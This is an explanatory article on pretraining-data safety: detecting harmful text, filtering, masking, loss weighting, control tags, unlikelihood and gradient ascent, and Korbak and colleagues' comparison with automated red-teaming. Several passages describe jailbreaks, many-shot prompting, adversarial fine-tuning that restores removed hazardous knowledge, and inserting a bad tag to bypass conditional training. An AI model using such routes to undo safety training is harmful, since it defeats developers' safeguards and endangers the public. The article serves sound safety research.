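# Handling undesirable pretraining data: filtering, control tags, loss weighting and training against flagged text

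## What counts as undesirable pretraining data, and how is it found?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it mainly through pretraining, in which they run an enormous amount of text, most of it scraped from the web, through the network and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Undesirable pretraining data is the part of that text whose content the developer does not want the finished model to reproduce, such as insults, private addresses or instructions for making weapons. A developer can delete such text, label it, reduce its influence on training or train against it, but must first find it in a corpus too large for people to read.

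### From web text to an assistant

At every position in a training document, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Training lowers the sum of these losses over all documents, and losses on a chemistry lesson and a threat are counted the same way. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining as imitation of internet text, including its falsehoods, offensive comments, personal details and buggy code. As an example of current scale, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

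Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half, gave the first halves to five models and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. Even after a harmless opening, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of producing a toxic continuation in at least one of the 25 samples, and GPT-2 had a 48% chance. A continuation counted as toxic if a commercial classifier put the probability that it was rude or disrespectful at 0.5 or more. The models are old, but developers still pretrain on the same next-token objective.

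Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, here of example conversations) with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Most of a chatbot's conversational manner, including its refusals, comes from this stage. Some developers, including Reflection AI, add a midtraining or "annealing" stage between pretraining and post-training, which uses a mix richer in technical and instructional text.

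### Knowledge and behaviour

Undesirable text can give a model unwanted knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or unwanted behaviour, such as answering a user's question with an insult. Complying with harmful requests is also behaviour, whatever the quality of the help. Leaking personal data involves both, since a memorised phone number is a fact, but it counts as behaviour here because developers object to the model repeating the number to strangers.

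*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scientific and engineering facts, which are precise and come from a small subset of documents, from tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to attempt whatever a user asks, which require no precise knowledge. This gives some reason to expect filtering to work better on the facts than on the tendencies, though the distinction began as speculation about conflicting results, and the study did not set out to test it.

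Much hazardous knowledge is also dual-use. For example, the same virology can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that in such cases a developer cares more about which abilities the user can access than which ones the model has. It still favours filtering, arguing that post-training safeguards are not yet robust enough to rely on. The paper also separates filtering for dangerous capabilities from filtering for misalignment, where the suspect text might be stories about treacherous AI systems or descriptions of how researchers monitor models.

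### Word lists, classifiers and judges

Matching strings is the way to flag text that takes the least compute. It works well for personal data with a fixed format. Korbak and colleagues used pattern rules to catch email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, and a trained recogniser to catch names. To flag topics, developers compile word lists. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, then kept the 6,178 that occurred disproportionately in such papers. They treated any document containing two or more of these terms as suspect.

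However, words without context are a crude guide to whether text is undesirable. That list includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in much harmless writing. Lists also miss harmful text that uses no telltale vocabulary. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) find the same fault in profanity checkers and in filters that block web addresses, in *Safety Pretraining*.

A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to give each passage a score, which can often be read as the probability that the passage is harmful. It can use context, but it also picks up biases in its training labels. Gehman and colleagues report that toxicity detectors rely heavily on swearwords and slurs, and overestimate toxicity in text that is written in African American English or contains a phrase such as "I'm a gay man". A developer who filters on those scores removes some text by and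 about minorities along with the abuse.

The most flexible option is to give a general-purpose language model a written definition of harm and have it judge each passage. Running a large judge over trillions of tokens is too expensive, so developers tend to use it on a sample and train a cheaper model on its verdicts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of web text from 0 (safe) to 5, then scored the full corpus with both a mid-sized judge and a small classifier trained on those grades. They kept the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to misses.

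Each of these tools acts on a chosen unit of text. Korbak and colleagues scored individual sentences for toxicity, while O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. It is also possible to flag individual tokens.

### Thresholds, precision and recall

The developer picks a threshold to turn each document's score into a decision about whether to flag it. The developer can then measure the filter's precision, which is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and its recall, which is the share of harmful documents that it flags.

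A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000 documents, 50 of them harmful, and a classifier scores every document for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The developer discards any that score at or above a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter.

| Threshold | Documents discarded | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, lost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 75% | 60% |
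| 0.3 | 120 | 47 | 3 | 73 | 39% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 | 17% | 100% |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches 17 more harmful documents but also removes 63 more harmless ones. Catching the last three harmful documents removes another 177 harmless ones. If the target domain (the material a developer wants the model not to learn) is weapons biology, the harmless documents removed will mostly be immunology lectures and vaccine papers, because those look most like the target. *DETER* (2026) points out that documents from the target domain that the classifier misses remain available for ordinary pretraining.

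Precision also depends on how rare the harmful text is. With 5 harmful documents per 1,000 instead of 50, the same classifier at the 0.3 threshold would catch about 5 and still discard some 76 harmless ones, a precision of around 6%. Published figures therefore need careful reading. O'Brien and colleagues report that their word list had 98% recall and 58% precision on a test set of labelled papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% precision once they added web pages. But those pages came from ones the list had already caught, so neither precision figure describes the open web. Their filtering runs allow a rough estimate of the list's precision on pretraining data. The list caught 8.42% of pretraining documents, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 then flagged some of these as harmful, amounting to 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier was right, only about one in nine of the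 documents the list caught was harmful.

Such a second stage adds little compute because the second model, which needs more compute per document, processes only what the first has flagged. The whole pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to training compute. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105, the setting used for the main experiments, raised the share of midtraining documents removed by the two stages from 2.02% to 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much.

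Good scores on a test set do not guarantee a good filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One method compares two language models, one of them specialised on harmful text, and flags any document that the specialised model predicts much better. They ranked most of the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on test documents written by a language model. A large prompted judge came first at 0.96 and a small fine-tuned classifier second at 0.94. But when they filtered real pretraining data with the classifier and then the judge, the model trained on the result scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic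 ones, and they settled on the small classifier alone.

### Why act before post-training?

Leaving the corpus alone and teaching the assistant to refuse would be simpler, because post-training uses far less data and developers can correct mistakes in it without pretraining a new model.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, relays the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it from the weights. A fair amount of evidence supports this. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, and that fine-tuning on as few as 10 adversarial examples can undo it. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues trained a safety-tuned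 model of 1.7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and its average rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 11.58 percentage points. Larger models may behave differently, though Korbak and colleagues note that they are, if anything, more resistant to forgetting what they learned in pretraining.

Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. The usual baseline, RMU, fine-tunes the model to scramble its internal representations of target-domain text while leaving those of other text roughly unchanged. Chen and colleagues consider existing methods unreliable because these methods have difficulty removing harmful content without impairing the model's other abilities.

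Keeping dangerous information out of the training data is appealing because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it, a capability that was "never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor use or recall copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) regards training data curation as a state-of-the-art way to make these models withstand modification. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that a model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool.

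### How to tell whether a method worked

Every method of handling flagged text can be judged by how much harm remains, how much useful ability the model loses, and how well the result holds up under attack.

Researchers usually measure remaining harmful knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on material close to weapons knowledge but judged safe to publish. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and a fall from 45% to 35% means that the model has lost half of its above-chance knowledge. Guessing strategies can also inflate scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they also tested on subsets designed to prevent such shortcuts. For harmful behaviour, researchers typically measure the average toxicity of sampled text or the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests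 or adversarial prompts with which the model complies.

A model loses ability first in subjects close to the one being filtered. A biology filter may hurt school biology but leave history and law untouched, so a single average over many subjects can hide the damage. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report biology separately from the other subjects in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. For an assistant, needless refusals are also a loss. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

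Robustness depends on what the attacker can do. Someone with access only to the chat window can try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its developers trained it not to do. Some jailbreaks are role-play stories, and others are odd strings found by computer search. The attacker can also fill the prompt with examples of the unwanted task. For example, O'Brien and colleagues placed 16 solved questions from the hazardous domain before the one they wanted answered.

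Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model. Harmless fine-tuning uses unrelated data, such as Wikipedia articles or mathematics problems, and may unintentionally remove a safeguard. Adversarial fine-tuning uses text from the target domain to restore the suppressed ability. The version in *Deep Ignorance* ran twice through 24,453 biology papers, 305 million tokens in total, and took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. Tamper resistance is the amount of such training, in steps or tokens, that a model can undergo before the ability returns.

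## What can a trainer do with a flagged passage?

Almost every way of handling a flagged passage amounts to changing the training loss. The exception is gradient routing, which leaves the loss unchanged but restricts which weights the flagged text can update.

### The push on one token

Ordinary pretraining, also called maximum likelihood, minimises

loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens).

Suppose a web comment contains the sentence "You are a complete idiot", and after the first four words the model gives "idiot" a probability of p = 0.2. The model outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising one token's logit therefore makes that token more likely and all the others less likely.

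Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, derive how the loss acts on each logit. Training pushes the observed token's logit up by 1 − p and every other token's logit down by that token's own probability. At p = 0.2, "idiot" is pushed up by 0.8, and the rest of the vocabulary shares a push of −0.8. At p = 0.01, "idiot" would be pushed up by 0.99. These figures, and those below for the other methods, are illustrative calculations from the formulas, not experimental measurements. They show only direction and relative strength, because the optimiser changes the weights rather than the logits themselves.

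Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, distinguish a token's role as a target, which the model learns to predict, from its role as context, which the model learns to use in predicting later tokens. The loss on a token covers only its role as a target. For example, if a trainer switches off the loss on an insult but keeps it on a moderator's reply, "Please keep this civil", the model can still learn how people respond to insults.

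### Leaving the passage out

Document filtering sets the loss to zero for every token in a flagged document. This reduces the push on "idiot" to 0, but also the push on the moderator's reply. Korbak and colleagues averaged the scores of a document's sentences and dropped the document if the average fell below a threshold, so a single insult can survive in a long, otherwise harmless document. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed by repeating the remaining documents. If a filter removes a fraction f of the tokens, the model trains on the rest 1/(1 − f) times on average, or 1.25 times when f is 20%.

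Loss masking is more selective:

loss = −Σ (1 − m) log p,

where m is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other. The push on "idiot" is again 0, but the model still learns to predict the reply, with the insult available as context. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) uses masking for this reason. Its aim is a model that can understand harmful text and respond to it safely without being able to write it, and most of the training signal for understanding comes from harmless tokens that follow harmful ones.

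Masking the loss is a drawback if the aim is to keep the model ignorant of the flagged content, because the model still reads the masked tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that it can form useful representations of them. The paper therefore also tests removal, which masks the loss and replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. The model then never sees the flagged tokens, but it has to predict the rest of the document from text with gaps. A trainer can also leave the tokens in place and block attention to them, attention being the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. *Surprise Masking* (2026), a study of private data, compares blocking attention with masking the loss, shrinking the gradient from the selected tokens, and discarding the whole training example.

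Yuan and colleagues show that masking can fail even when the trainer knows exactly which tokens are bad. They replaced about 10% of training tokens with wrong words that a language model had chosen to fit the preceding text, and measured the damage as the increase in loss on clean text. Masking the loss at the corrupted positions repaired none of the damage, and in one of the two models tested, a version of GPT-2, it increased the damage by 13%. They then kept the loss at every position and added a learned "unreliable" mark to the input at the corrupted ones, which repaired about 40% of the damage in both models. Their explanation is that plausible errors do more harm as context than as targets, and masking the loss leaves them in the context.

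The comparison was slightly uneven, because masking also discarded a tenth of the training targets. The corrupted words were random mistakes rather than abuse or weapons knowledge, and the test measured how well the model predicted clean text. So the experiment does not show that masking fails to stop a model from learning harmful material. It does give a reason to decide separately which tokens to act on and which of their two roles to change.

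### Learning less from the passage

Instead of choosing between full loss and none, a trainer can multiply the loss by a weight. In reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007 as a reinforcement learning method for controlling robots, the weight depends on a graded score R:

loss = −Σ exp(R/β) log p.

For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues set R to minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence is toxic. A harmless sentence has R near 0 and a weight near 1. The constant β determines how sharply the weight falls as R decreases. If the insult has R = −0.9 and β is 0.5, the weight is exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. The push on "idiot" is then about +0.13 instead of +0.8. At p = 0.01, the push is about +0.16.

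The weight is an exponential, so it is never negative, and this method slows learning from flagged text but never trains the model against it. How much that matters depends on whether harmless text appears in the same contexts. If an insult follows a certain kind of opening 20% of the time and harmless text follows it the other 80%, a well-trained model would produce the insults about 4% of the time if they were given a weight of 0.17. But if a fact appears only in flagged text, there is no alternative for the model to learn instead, and it can still learn the fact given enough repetition. Weighting is therefore better suited in principle to reducing a behaviour than to keeping a model from acquiring knowledge.

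The choice of β can also leave the method with almost no effect. Korbak and colleagues used β = 1 for toxicity, so a sentence the classifier was certain was toxic still kept 37% of its weight. For personal data they used β = 10, with R equal to minus the number of detected items per character. Under the published formula, a 100-character sentence containing one phone number then has R = −0.01 and a weight of 0.999, almost the same as in ordinary training.

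Advantage-weighted regression compares the score with what one would expect in that context. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) introduced it as a reinforcement learning algorithm built on the reward-weighted version. It replaces R in the exponent with the advantage A = R − V, where V is an estimate of the score. In Korbak and colleagues' version, a small extra output on the language model produces V at every token, and training improves both outputs together:

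loss = −α Σ exp(A/β) log p + (1 − α) Σ (V − R)².

Here α sets the balance between predicting text and predicting scores. With R = −0.9 and β = 0.5 as before, a polite discussion with V = −0.1 gives an advantage of −0.8 and a push on "idiot" of about +0.16 before the factor α. In a thread that is already abusive, with V = −0.6, the advantage is −0.3 and the push is +0.44, so the model learns more from insults where they are expected. It also learns more from unexpected courtesy, because a harmless sentence with R = 0 in the abusive thread would have a weight of about 3.3.

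### Labelling the passage

Conditional training leaves the loss function alone and changes the text. The trainer inserts a control tag before each segment, which is a sentence in prose or a line in computer code. A segment gets a good tag if its score reaches a threshold and a bad tag if it does not. The model then trains on the tagged text as usual:

loss = −log p(tag 1, segment 1, tag 2, segment 2, …).

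If "idiot" has probability 0.2 after a bad tag and the first four words, the push is still +0.8, and if the probability is 0.01, the push is +0.99. The model learns the insult at full strength, but as something that follows a bad tag.

In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats alignment as a form of Bayesian inference, in which one starts with a model of all text and conditions it on evidence about what people want. The same reasoning applies to tags. Suppose insults again make up 20% of what follows some opening, and the classifier puts a bad tag on 95% of insults and on 5% of harmless sentences. Insults then make up 1.3% of the sentences with a good tag and 83% of those with a bad tag. A model that has learned these frequencies will seldom produce an insult after a good tag, even though it has learned from all the insults. If the classifier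 catches only half of the insults, their share after a good tag rises to 12%.

Korbak and colleagues trace the method to earlier work on controlling generated text, including papers by Ficler and Goldberg in 2017 and Keskar and colleagues in 2019. They found that it worked substantially better when they tagged every segment instead of each document. They also left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability with a negligible increase in unwanted output. They suspect this helped because their test of general ability used untagged text, which would otherwise have been unfamiliar to the model.

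When generating text with this method, the developer has to start the output with a good tag and, because the model has also learned to predict tags, stop it from producing a bad one later. For prose, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both tags to zero after the opening tag. For code, they blocked only the bad tag and deleted the good tags from the finished program. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a variant that tags only hazardous sentences and omits the tag positions from the loss, so the model does not learn to write the tag. The model still retains the hazardous knowledge under either approach, and anyone who holds the weights can put a bad tag in the prompt.

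A control tag also differs from the "unreliable" mark in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The model received that mark only after predicting the marked token, so the mark affected only how the model used the token as context. A tag placed before a segment can change both how the model predicts the segment and how it uses the segment later.

### Training against the passage

Unlikelihood training keeps the ordinary loss on unflagged text and gives each flagged token the loss

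−α log(1 − p),

where α is a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. This loss is smallest when p is 0. With α = 1, the push on the token's logit is −p, or −0.2 for "idiot" at p = 0.2. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, invented the method to stop language models from repeating themselves. In their version, the model learned to predict the token that came next in the training text and, at the same position, to avoid other tokens that had appeared earlier. Korbak and colleagues apply the penalty to the observed token itself whenever its segment is flagged, so the model gets no example of what it should have written instead.

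Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so the loss on a flagged token becomes +log p and the push on its logit becomes −(1 − p), which is −0.8 for "idiot". *DETER* interleaves ascent on flagged documents with ordinary pretraining, and credits the objective to 2023 work by Jang and colleagues on removing private information from trained models.

The two methods behave very differently as p changes. The table includes a token with p = 0.95, such as a full stop at the end of an obvious sentence.

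| Method | Push at p = 0.95 | Push at p = 0.2 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | +0.05 | +0.80 | +0.99 |
| Document filtering or loss masking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward weighting (R = −0.9, β = 0.5) | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Conditional training, after a bad tag | +0.05 | +0.80 | +0.99 |
| Unlikelihood (α = 1) | −0.95 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.05 | −0.80 | −0.99 |

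Unlikelihood pushes less on a token as the token becomes less likely. Once "idiot" is down to 1%, the remaining push is −0.01, and the ordinary loss on other text dominates. Ascent instead pushes harder as the token becomes less likely, and log p has no minimum at which training could settle. *DETER* also tests a truncated version that stops pushing on a token once its probability falls below that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

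Persistent pressure against flagged text is risky because the weights that help predict it also help predict other text. For example, a network predicts medical articles using many of the same weights it uses for grammar, numbers and biology elsewhere. *DETER* suggests that ascent early in pretraining may disrupt such shared features, because the model has not yet separated the features specific to medicine from those it uses for other text. The paper offers this as one possible explanation of its results and does not test it directly.

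Unlikelihood has the opposite weakness. It pushes hardest on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, which in a flagged sentence are mostly punctuation and common words that the model needs in all text. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that penalising them destabilises training and forces the model to unlearn basic features of language. Mu and colleagues also warn of instability, but part of their argument overstates the problem. They note that unlikelihood multiplies the push on every other token by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when the penalised token's probability p is 0.99, and conclude that gradients explode. But the other tokens then share a probability of only 0.01, so their pushes add up to 0.99, no more than ordinary training can produce. The real difficulty is that unlikelihood pushes hard on tokens that ordinary training would barely change. A small α reduces this problem.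 Mu and colleagues suggest values such as 0.0001, while Korbak and colleagues used 1 for toxicity and personal data and 0.01 for code style.

Neither method specifies what should replace the flagged token. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) observes that a model can lower this kind of loss by moving probability to a few alternatives, by spreading it widely, or by getting worse at prediction in general. Both unlikelihood and ascent push the other tokens up in proportion to their current probabilities. If the flagged token "idiot" has p = 0.2 and "moron" has p = 0.4, unlikelihood gives "moron" a push of +0.1 and ascent gives it +0.4. The model may therefore replace one insult with another unless the training data contain enough flagged examples of both.

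### Labels, scores and mistakes

Document filtering needs only a yes-or-no label for each document, which makes it the easiest option to add to an existing training pipeline. Masking and unlikelihood can use labels for segments or single tokens, and with finer labels they affect less of the harmless text. Ascent can work with document labels, as in *DETER*, but the trainer has to choose how strongly to apply it. Reward weighting and advantage weighting need a graded score, but they don't require a yes-or-no decision on doubtful text. With β = 0.5, for example, a sentence that a classifier considers equally likely to be toxic or harmless gets a weight of 0.37. Conditional training needs a label for each segment and control over how the finished model generates text, which a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

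The effect of a false alarm also depends on the method. If a classifier flags a vaccine lecture by mistake, filtering removes the whole lecture. Masking only stops the model from being trained to predict the flagged words. Conditional training still teaches those words, but may make the model less likely to use them after a good tag. Unlikelihood and ascent train the model against the lecture. *DETER* raises this problem for its own method and notes that ascent can use a different set of documents from the ones the filter removes. In its main experiments, the filter removed the documents ranked most medical, up to 20% of all tokens, while ascent used only the top 5%, where false alarms should be rarer.

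## Which training objective won the first head-to-head comparison?

Conditional training won, though not on every task or by every measure. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues pretrained small models with the ordinary loss and with five alternatives: document filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. They concluded that developers should build human preferences into pretraining from the start. At the time, almost all work on such preferences dealt with already pretrained models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models' behaviour, lists the comparison among the works that began this line of research and still calls pretraining's role in shaping a model's dispositions "understudied".

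### Three tasks and one model size

All the models used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for that size under published scaling laws. The training text for the toxicity and personal data tasks came from the Pile, a large public text collection. The third task was to generate code that follows PEP8, the Python style guide, and its training data came from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub.

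An automatic scorer labelled the training data for each task. Detoxify, a classifier trained mostly on online comments, scored toxicity. The personal-data detector counted names of places and organisations as well as people, so a model could improve its score just by avoiding names. For code, a style checker counted violations per character. Code that breaks the style guide can still work, so this task is the least related to safety of the three.

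Korbak and colleagues set very strict thresholds for toxicity. A sentence got the good tag only if Detoxify gave it a probability of being toxic below about 0.00056, and only about 5% of sentences passed. The unlikelihood run penalised every sentence above 0.00078. A sentence with a 0.1% probability of being toxic therefore got a bad tag in one run and a penalty in the other. The good tag marked unusually clean text, while most of the text with bad tags was harmless. The document filter was also strict. It kept only about the best-scoring quarter of the documents, so the model trained on each of them about four times.

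### Measuring unwanted output and ability

The team measured harm mainly by the average misalignment score that the task's scorer gave to 4,096 samples from each model. The samples were 10 to 128 tokens long. The models received no prompt, except for the conditionally trained one, which received a tag marking good text.

For general ability, the team measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, which was over a thousand times larger. They took 4,096 texts that GPT-3 had written and estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as

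KL ≈ average of log [p(text under GPT-3) / p(text under the small model)].

If GPT-3 gives one of its own texts a probability 1,000 times higher than the small model does, that text contributes log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the average. A lower average is better. For code, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, a model specialised in programming, replaced GPT-3.

This proxy favours ordinary training because GPT-3 was also trained to imitate web text with the ordinary loss. A model that has learned never to write insults is penalised for every insult in GPT-3's samples. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also tested the models' abilities directly. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the team fine-tuned every toxicity and personal-data model separately on eight of them. This fine-tuning tests how useful a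 model's internal representations are, whatever text the model tends to write. In HumanEval, a model writes short programs, which are run against test cases. The pass@100 score is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

### Conditional training and filtering

On toxicity, the average misalignment score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction of 92%. If every sample had been either clearly toxic or clearly harmless, this would mean a drop from about 58 toxic samples in 4,096 to four or five. The worst samples improved by a similar factor. Conditional training also stayed closer to GPT-3 on this task than the other alternatives to ordinary training did.

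The winning objective was the only alternative to ordinary training on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks, meaning that no other alternative matched it on both misalignment and divergence while beating it on one of them. Its accuracy on LAMBADA was slightly higher than that of ordinary training, probably because the model still learned from all the text.

Conditional training lost its lead on code. Filtering produced fewer style violations, although a caption in the paper calls conditional training strictly optimal there. On HumanEval, filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat conditional training. Only filtering caught up with ordinary training, and only on pass@100.

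Filtering was best or second best at reducing unwanted output on every task, but it diverged the most from GPT-3 of any method on personal data and code. The drop in capability looked smaller on direct tests. Filtering's GLUE average was within about a point of ordinary training's on both text tasks, and its pass@100 result on code was as good as ordinary training's.

The divergence penalty is also weak evidence of how much a narrower filter would degrade a model. Discarding three quarters of a small corpus greatly reduces the variety of text a model trains on. O'Brien and colleagues removed a far smaller share of a much larger corpus, and their filtered models needed only slightly more than one pass over the remaining data to match the baseline's 550 billion training tokens.

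### The weighting methods

Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression reduced unwanted output only slightly, and on the toxicity task they made the model much less capable. The table gives the average GLUE scores that Korbak and colleagues report for the two text tasks. A model that started from random weights and was trained only on the GLUE tasks scored 53.4.

| Pretraining method | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
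|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Document filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Differences of less than a point mean little. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.4 and 0.9, and they come from repeating the fine-tuning three times, which leaves out variation between pretraining runs.

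The weights probably did not cause reward weighting's very poor score of 58.2 on toxicity. At β = 1 they left the loss on harmless sentences almost unchanged, so a model trained that way should be close to an ordinary one. However, the two weighting methods also used a batch size of 1,024 on toxicity, against 64 for all the other methods. The batch size is the number of text sequences processed before each update to the model. With the amount of text fixed, a batch 16 times larger means a sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, where every method used a batch size of 64, reward weighting was only two points below ordinary training and advantage weighting was level with it.

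Too few updates probably caused at least part of the loss of ability on toxicity. The small reduction in unwanted output is unsurprising, because the chosen β left reward weighting so close to ordinary training. The team picked β by comparing runs on misalignment and divergence, so sharper weighting may have been worse overall. Still, these results are weak evidence against loss weighting in general, and mainly show that two particular versions were not worth using at these settings.

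### Unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially but made little difference to personal data or code style. Its effect on ability also varied. It matched ordinary training on LAMBADA in the personal-data task but did very badly on LAMBADA in the toxicity task. It was consistently the worst method on HumanEval.

The strict threshold probably explains much of the damage in the toxicity task, since part of the training pushed the model away from ordinary sentences.

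A later experiment, in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used the penalty more sparingly. The researchers continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The researchers applied the unlikelihood penalty only to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99, because they had found that also applying it to sentences that were less clearly toxic slightly degraded the model.

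They measured the side effects with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. On general web text, the unlikelihood model and a model trained on the same data with the ordinary loss both had a perplexity of 10.83. On harmless Reddit text, unlikelihood raised perplexity from 17.41 to 17.91. The penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless text that resembled the toxic text, but the model also produced significantly less toxic output than the ordinary one. The two studies used different classifiers, so their thresholds are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the side effects of unlikelihood depend heavily on how much harmless text it penalises.

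The weak result on personal data may have a different cause, which is that the method tends to replace an unwanted token with a similar one. If the model becomes less likely to write one digit of a phone number, it will probably write another digit instead, and the detector will still count a phone number. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Ten rounds of red-teaming

The scores so far come from models writing freely. To see how the models responded to an adversary, Korbak and colleagues automated red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The adversary was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The toxicity search began with a pool of difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the other two began with handwritten ones. Each round then had three steps:

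1. Sample 512 responses to each new prompt from the target model, and give the prompt their average misalignment score.
2. Pick four prompts from the pool, favouring those with high scores.
3. Show these four to InstructGPT as examples, ask it for more prompts of the same kind, and add 20 new ones to the pool.

The team repeated this for ten rounds, in ten separate trials per model and task, and reported the average score over the whole pool. The conditionally trained model always had a good tag before the adversary's prompt, so the test did not cover attackers who can manipulate the tags. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* objects to conditional training because it is vulnerable to such attackers.

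Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. After ten rounds, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal data. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust on toxicity, and a check on a fixed set of difficult prompts confirmed this. On personal data, it was the least robust and the only alternative not significantly more robust than ordinary training.

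Among the listed examples of successful prompts, the strongest toxicity prompt for the ordinary model produced responses with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model's strongest prompt and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model's. On personal data, however, the strongest listed prompt worked better against conditional training than against ordinary training. Given a list of numbered email addresses, the conditionally trained model produced 0.058 detected items per character, or about one every 17 characters, which suggests that it simply continued the list. The highest figure listed for the ordinary model was 0.036. These are individual examples, and an invented address reveals nothing about a real person. But they show, as the average over the pool does not, that a good tag can fail when the prompt contains a strong pattern to continue.

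No method resisted the attacks completely. The average score for every alternative rose from round to round and had not clearly leveled off after ten rounds. Each trial added only 200 prompts written by a 2022 model, so the ranking applies to a fairly weak attacker.

### Feedback from the start or only late in training

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the methods work as well when applied later in training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and switched them to each of the five alternatives for the remaining tokens. None of these runs matched conditional training from the start on any task.

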